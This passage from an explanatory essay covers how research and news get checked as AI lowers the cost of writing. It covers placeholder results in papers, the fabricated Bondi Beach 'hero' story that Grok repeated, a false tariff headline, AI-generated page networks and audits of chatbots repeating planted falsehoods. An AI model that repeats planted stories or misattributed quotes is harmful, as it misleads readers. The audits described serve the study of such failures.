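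Mathematicians use the ideas in a proof to prove other things, as well as to know that a statement is true. Aaronson expects that people who understood all 372 papers would find many new uses for them, including practical ones. AI could also find these uses. But as long as people decide what to fund, teach and publish, they need someone to tell them which of several hundred correct results matter. Lean accepts trivial theorems as readily as great ones, so a conference whose subject suits machine checking better than most is now asking its authors for videos.

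### Results that need new data

No software can check a clinical trial the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. A proof contains everything needed to check it, but a paper about patients or voters reports what somebody observed at a particular time. A reviewer can check whether the conclusions follow from the numbers but has to take the numbers on trust.

Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv papers that contain notes marking results as placeholders, or blanks where results should be. One ICLR submission described the figures in five of its tables as "simulated placeholder results" that the authors should replace with real ones. Shah cautions that the notes do not prove that anyone meant to deceive or that AI was involved. Thirty papers are a very small share of the total, but a reader can recognise placeholder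 figures only if the author forgot to delete the note, because the tables would otherwise look like any others.

Some invented data can be detected from the numbers alone. Surgisphere reported more COVID-19 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded, and the side-effect rates Fujii reported varied less than expected by chance. Software can easily run such checks on every submission. These checks catch careless fraud, but someone with an AI model can run the same checks and adjust the numbers until they pass. Then only inspecting the original records or repeating the study can reveal the fraud.

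Repeating studies is slow. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers gave enough detail to design a repeat without asking the authors, some of whom did not help. The team completed 50 of the experiments in eight years. AI could have drafted the protocols quickly, but it could not have made the cells and mice grow faster.

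| What a reader wants to know | How to check | Typical cost | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a cited paper exist? | Look it up | Cents | Whether it supports the claim |
| Is a formal proof valid? | Run Lean | Computing time | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Do the results follow from the data? | Rerun the analysis | Minutes to days, if the authors share data and code | Whether the data are real |
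| Is the effect real? | Collect new data | Months to years | Whether the new study differed in some important way |

AI has made papers less work to write in every field, but it has made them much less work to check only where the reader already has the evidence. In the first three rows of the table, a journal that automates the check can keep up with almost any number of papers. In the last row, each extra paper adds to a queue that was already years long.

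Journals can make some papers easier to check by requiring authors to deposit raw data and code, or to let an auditor see records that have to stay private. If the *Lancet* had required access to Surgisphere's hospital records before publication, it could have rejected the paper when the company refused, without anyone having to repeat the study.

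## Journalism: audits and cases of fast-moving errors

A reporter covering an attack or a government decision has to collect facts that nobody can look up yet, as a scientist does when repeating an experiment. The reporter often has less than an hour before a rival publishes, while the scientist may take years.

### How a newsroom checks a breaking story

Suppose a video seems to show a bystander wrestling a rifle from a gunman, and a reporter wants to name the bystander. She checks the video by finding the earliest copy and comparing the buildings and light with the supposed place and time. She then looks for somebody who knows the man, asks how they know it is him, and tries to confirm the name with a second person who did not get it from the first. An editor decides whether this is enough. If it isn't, the newsroom can withhold the name, or say who reported it and that the newsroom has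 not confirmed it.

Under time pressure, reporters mostly skip the checks that depend on other people. A reporter can compare a video with a street map in minutes, but a relative may not want to talk and a press officer may not answer the phone. Attributing the name to another outlet takes no time, so reporters often do that instead of confirming it by phone. This is honest, but if ten outlets attribute a name to the same report, readers may think ten newsrooms have confirmed it.

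According to Vision of Humanity, the first coverage of an attack typically deals with who the attackers were, how many people died and what witnesses saw, while information is still incomplete.

### The invented hero of Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, took a gun from one of them. That evening a website calling itself The Daily credited this to "Edward Crabtree", a fictitious 43-year-old IT professional. Two AI detectors classed the article as probably AI-written, according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025). The times below are in Sydney time and come mostly from Startup Daily's account and one by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

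| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:40 pm | The attack begins |
| About 6:45 pm | Al Ahmed disarms a gunman |
| About 7:45 pm | Video of him is circulating on X |
| 9:46 pm | Earliest known post of the Crabtree article on X |
| By about 11:00 pm | The television network 7News has identified al Ahmed |
| 12:20 am | Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls the Crabtree story AI-generated disinformation |
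| 12:25 am | Grok, X's chatbot, tells a user that Crabtree was the hero |
| 4:00 am | Grok still sometimes repeats the story, hours after calling it fake |
| By 9:11 am | The fact-checking site Lead Stories has published a correction |

For about two hours, people had a video of a hero but didn't know his name, and the fake article supplied one. Making the article took little work. The journalist who covered the case for Startup Daily needed only five minutes to get a commercial chatbot to pick a news event, invent a contradictory version and build a news site around it.

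Grok could also have easily rejected the article before answering, even without knowing the real name, by checking the website's registration or the date of the attack. *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter* (Schenk, 2025) reports that the website was registered on the day of the attack. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) points out that the article put the attack on Saturday afternoon, although it happened on Sunday evening.

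Finding the right name required a reporter to speak to relatives. *Bondi hero who disarmed gunman identified as local father Ahmed al Ahmed* (Renouf, 2025) describes how al Ahmed's cousin spoke to 7News outside the hospital. The BBC verified the video itself but cited 7News for what the family had said, and Schenk's fact-check cited the BBC. NPR (2025), the American public broadcaster, attributed the name to "several news reports" and told readers that it had not verified the man's identity. The name therefore reached most of the world, including the volunteers who wrote Community Notes about it, through a handful of conversations with relatives.

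Many outlets also mistakenly called al Ahmed the owner of a fruit shop. It later emerged that he had a convenience store, according to AAP FactCheck's *Fake quotes fuel Bondi Beach attack disinformation*. By then, a Facebook page had invented a quotation in which he said he wanted to go back to work because "People still need fruit".

The Crabtree story lasted even though it was corrected quickly. 7News had the right name about 75 minutes after the earliest known post. If reposts of the false story had the typical half-life of 6.25 hours, about 87% of them were still to come. Indicator dates the first expert warnings about the website to about 11 pm as well, before Ruser's post. But people who shared the false name often wanted a reason to reject the true one, because al Ahmed was a Muslim immigrant. According to Startup Daily, users typically called on Grok to contradict posts that praised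 him.

The number of people who saw the story is uncertain. The Journal's *Conspiracies, false identities, and AI feature in misinformation shared after Sydney shooting* reports 122.5 million views for one post on X. That would be about 45 times the average for posts with Community Notes in Slaughter and colleagues' data, so the figure needs confirmation. Startup Daily's writer doubted that Grok's own replies had spread widely.

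The story also took up time that volunteers could have spent checking other claims. Indicator found 358 Community Notes about al Ahmed's identity from the first three days. On the day of the attack, such notes made up more than 11% of all Community Notes written.

AFR's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025) reports that on the night of the attack, social media users confused one of the gunmen with another Sydney man of the same name, and that established newsrooms, including CBS News, repeated the error. The innocent man posted videos begging people to stop. Police responded quickly to a different rumour about further attacks in nearby suburbs, announcing that they had no reports of any incident at Dover Heights. They could check that claim against their own records, and the correction was urgent because frightened people were already locking down another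 Hanukkah event.

### A false headline on Wall Street

On 7 April 2025, while share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs, a headline reported that he was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. It attributed this to Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council. Nothing suggests that AI was involved. *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) and *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (CNN, 2025) give enough detail to reconstruct the events almost to the minute, in New York time.

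| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 am | Asked about a pause on Fox News, Hassett says the president will decide |
| 10:09 am | Share prices are climbing, and the headline is reportedly reaching trading desks |
| 10:11 am | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts it |
| 10:13 am | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with 850,000 followers, posts it |
| 10:14 am | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear |
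| 10:15 am | CNBC's presenters read the headline on air, and a banner soon repeats it |
| 10:19 am | Reuters sends an alert, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 am | CNBC reports that the White House calls the story "fake news" |
| 10:38 am | A White House account on X denies it too |
| 12:28 pm | Reuters formally withdraws its alert |

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Prices had therefore started to rise before the first known post on X and peaked before Reuters sent its alert. X and the news agencies amplified the headline, but it seems to have begun among traders, and nobody has established who wrote it.

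Traders bought because of the headline, and journalists and account owners then took the rally as evidence that it was true. CNBC's presenters found the headline while looking for something to explain the jump in prices. The person behind the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had judged the headline credible "given the market movement".

One of the presenters said on air that CNBC was still trying to find the source, but the banner didn't say so. Jane Kirtley, a professor of media ethics, told Czopek that the missing step was getting a response from the White House before publishing. CNBC's Washington correspondent later got one and corrected the report 18 minutes after it was first broadcast. Reuters took over two hours to withdraw its alert, though it had updated its stories sooner. In 1918, the official denial of the false armistice came about four hours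 after the report reached New York.

Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause in some tariffs for every country except China. The headline was still false, since Hassett had not said it and the White House had denied it. But an investor who ignored the denial and kept their shares would have done well. A newsroom can check whether an official said something, but not what a president will decide two days later, and a denial from his staff is only evidence of what they are willing to say at the time.

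### Why one correction worked better

Accurate corrections to both false stories appeared within about 75 minutes, but the tariff story collapsed almost at once, while the Crabtree story was still circulating the next day. The outcomes differed mainly because of who had the correct information and what they stood to gain.

The White House knew what its policy was and wanted the rumour to stop. Anyone holding shares could lose money by believing a false headline for another ten minutes, so traders watched for a denial and acted on it within minutes. In Sydney, the people who knew al Ahmed were waiting for him to come out of surgery. 7News had a commercial reason to find them, because the first interview with a hero's family attracts viewers. But people who kept believing in Crabtree lost nothing. In Rogers's terms, copiers on X usually don't suffer for their mistakes, unlike copiers on Wall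 Street, where anyone who bought at 10:18 and sold at 10:41 lost money.

We know about these two stories because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the thousands of other stories that newsrooms around the world published on the same days were false. Maier's survey of American newspapers could estimate such a share because it did not start from known mistakes. The two cases are better evidence of how such errors happen. In both, the easiest check could have been made before publication, but nobody made it.

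### Pages and reporters that AI made up

The Crabtree website had two articles, but other operations publish far more. In November 2026, fact-checkers in Belgium and the Netherlands exposed a network of more than 750 Facebook pages that posted AI-generated stories for Belgian and Dutch readers. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026), whose author contributed to the investigation, reports that many of the pages appear to belong to a Vietnamese company called BeeUp. The investigators counted almost a million posts in two years. Many were harmless fiction about family quarrels or gossip about soap operas, but some falsely announced the deaths of celebrities, including the Dutch king and the cyclist Eddy Merckx, and others dealt with politics.

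A million posts in two years is about 1,370 a day, or fewer than two per page. People could write that many, and Lead Stories described similar Vietnamese networks in 2021, before modern chatbots. AI probably reduced the number of people needed to do it in Dutch, Polish or Swedish. The world's 440 or so fact-checking projects would each have to check three posts a day to keep up with this one network. The investigators instead traced the pages to their likely owner, much as journals can investigate a suspicious editor rather than one paper at a time. This is more efficient because it identifies hundreds of unreliable pages at once, but only Meta can remove them.

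The count does not measure what share of Facebook posts are false, or even what share of these posts anyone read. The network attracted attention because of its size and because some of its death hoaxes went viral.

Some publishers have used AI in the same way under the names of real newspapers. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* summarises an investigation by the website Futurism into a company that had bought dozens of legitimate publications. The company published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with invented credentials. When Futurism asked about them, the company deleted dozens of profiles and articles, and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It then kept publishing AI-generated stories, some under the byline "editorial team".

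Deleting an article is a poor way to correct it, because readers who relied on it find only an error page and cannot find out what was wrong. A retracted paper, by contrast, usually stays online with a notice. Here the correction also depended on outsiders, even though the company's own editors were in the best position to know that their reporters did not exist.

### Chatbots that answer questions about the news

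More people now get news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news, up three percentage points from a year earlier, and 16% of those under 35 did, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

The best-known audit of chatbots' answers comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Its researchers regularly ask the leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. In August 2025, for example, they asked whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a claim that The Decoder traces to a Russian influence operation. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers that month, up from 18% a year before. Over the same year, the chatbots gained the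 ability to search the web, so they stopped declining to answer.

A chatbot without live search can draw only on its training data, which may be months old. This delay accidentally kept a planted story out of the chatbot's answers on the day somebody planted it, and fact-checkers might have debunked it by the next training run. But the delay held back true reports too, so the chatbot was no use for that day's news. With live search, Grok could name al Ahmed within hours of the attack, but it could also repeat the planted story that named Crabtree instead.

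NewsGuard calls this a structural trade-off. The mechanism is real, but NewsGuard's figures support it less strongly than the headline suggests. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives results for the month before the jump. In the table, the debunked share for each August is 100% minus the other two figures.

| What the chatbot did with a false claim | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
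|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 75% | 65% |

By July 2025 refusals had fallen by 26 percentage points and false answers had risen by only two, so nearly all the lost refusals had become correct answers. False answers then rose by 15 points in a month, when hardly any refusals were left. Even so, the chatbots debunked more claims in August 2025 than they had a year earlier. Each round uses a new set of claims, and the list of chatbots varied slightly, so some months are probably harder than others. In January 2026, when the test covered ten claims, the rate of false answers was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

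Every question concerns a known falsehood, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary answers are false. If one news question in a hundred touched on such a claim, a 35% failure rate would mean that about one answer in 300 contained a planted story.

### Ordinary questions and misleading ones

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions that audiences had asked. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. That figure includes more than false answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing (31%), such as a link that did not support the claim, while 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers.

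In some of the mistakes, AI assistants attributed statements to journalists who had not made them. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France programme as if it were news, and altered the quotation. It also linked to a video from a different news organisation.

The chatbots did worst on stories that were still changing. 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll that was correct when a newspaper printed it can be wrong a week later, and a chatbot that finds the old article may not account for its date.

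In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, and refusals also became rarer. So chatbots were getting better at ordinary news questions over the same period in which NewsGuard's headline result suggested they were getting worse at questions about planted falsehoods.

In February 2026, a Stanford team tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six regional services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best of them chose the right answer about 95% of the time, but accuracy fell by 16 to 17% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with roughly 90% elsewhere, mostly because the chatbots failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English source on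 the same subject. When they found the right report, they almost always read it correctly.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also reports a four-day test using versions of the US and Canadian questions that each contained one false detail. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Someone who asks "Who's Edward Crabtree?" after an attack is also asking a question that contains a false detail. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the exact scores are out of date.

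An experiment from July 2026 is more favourable to chatbots, and unlike the others it compares them with what people would otherwise use. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They also left the stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did. A search engine counted as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context.

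Chatbots still repeat planted material. Reporters Without Borders found that they serve content from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). The problem is not unique to AI, since AI answers in NPR's experiment cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines did. It also extends beyond propaganda. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026).

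The audits agree most on what causes chatbots to fail. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers have also found that including fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve the answers. Giving less weight to websites that are only a few hours old could protect a chatbot from some planted stories, but someone would still have to publish a report for it to use instead.

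### Who pays for first-hand facts

Good news reports are sometimes harder for a chatbot to use than bad ones. The BBC blocks AI companies from collecting its articles without permission, while the people behind a site like The Daily have no reason to block them. Three of the six chatbots in the Stanford test almost never cited the BBC.

The BBC has an interest in the matter, because a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the newsroom that found it. According to the EBU report, the number of readers reaching the *Financial Times* from search engines has fallen by 25% to 30%. In a Reuters Institute survey that Stanford HAI cites, news executives expected to lose 43% of their traffic from Google search within three years. These executives also have an interest in the matter, but the losses at the *Financial Times* make their forecast plausible.

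Newsrooms may also lose trust over mistakes they did not make. In BBC research described in the EBU report, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, so many of them would presumably not suspect the summary.

Overall trust in news fell to 37% in 2026, its lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Many respondents disliked how publishers covered immigration, inflation and war, and more of them now get their news from social media, which they trust less, so the fall should not be attributed to AI. Trust in most individual news brands held up.

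Financial pressure on newsrooms is the more direct threat to correction. AI makes it even cheaper to rewrite other people's reports, but sending a reporter to wait outside a hospital costs as much as it ever did. A newsroom short of income will tend to do more rewriting and less first-hand reporting, which leaves fact-checkers and chatbots with fewer original accounts to check a rumour against.
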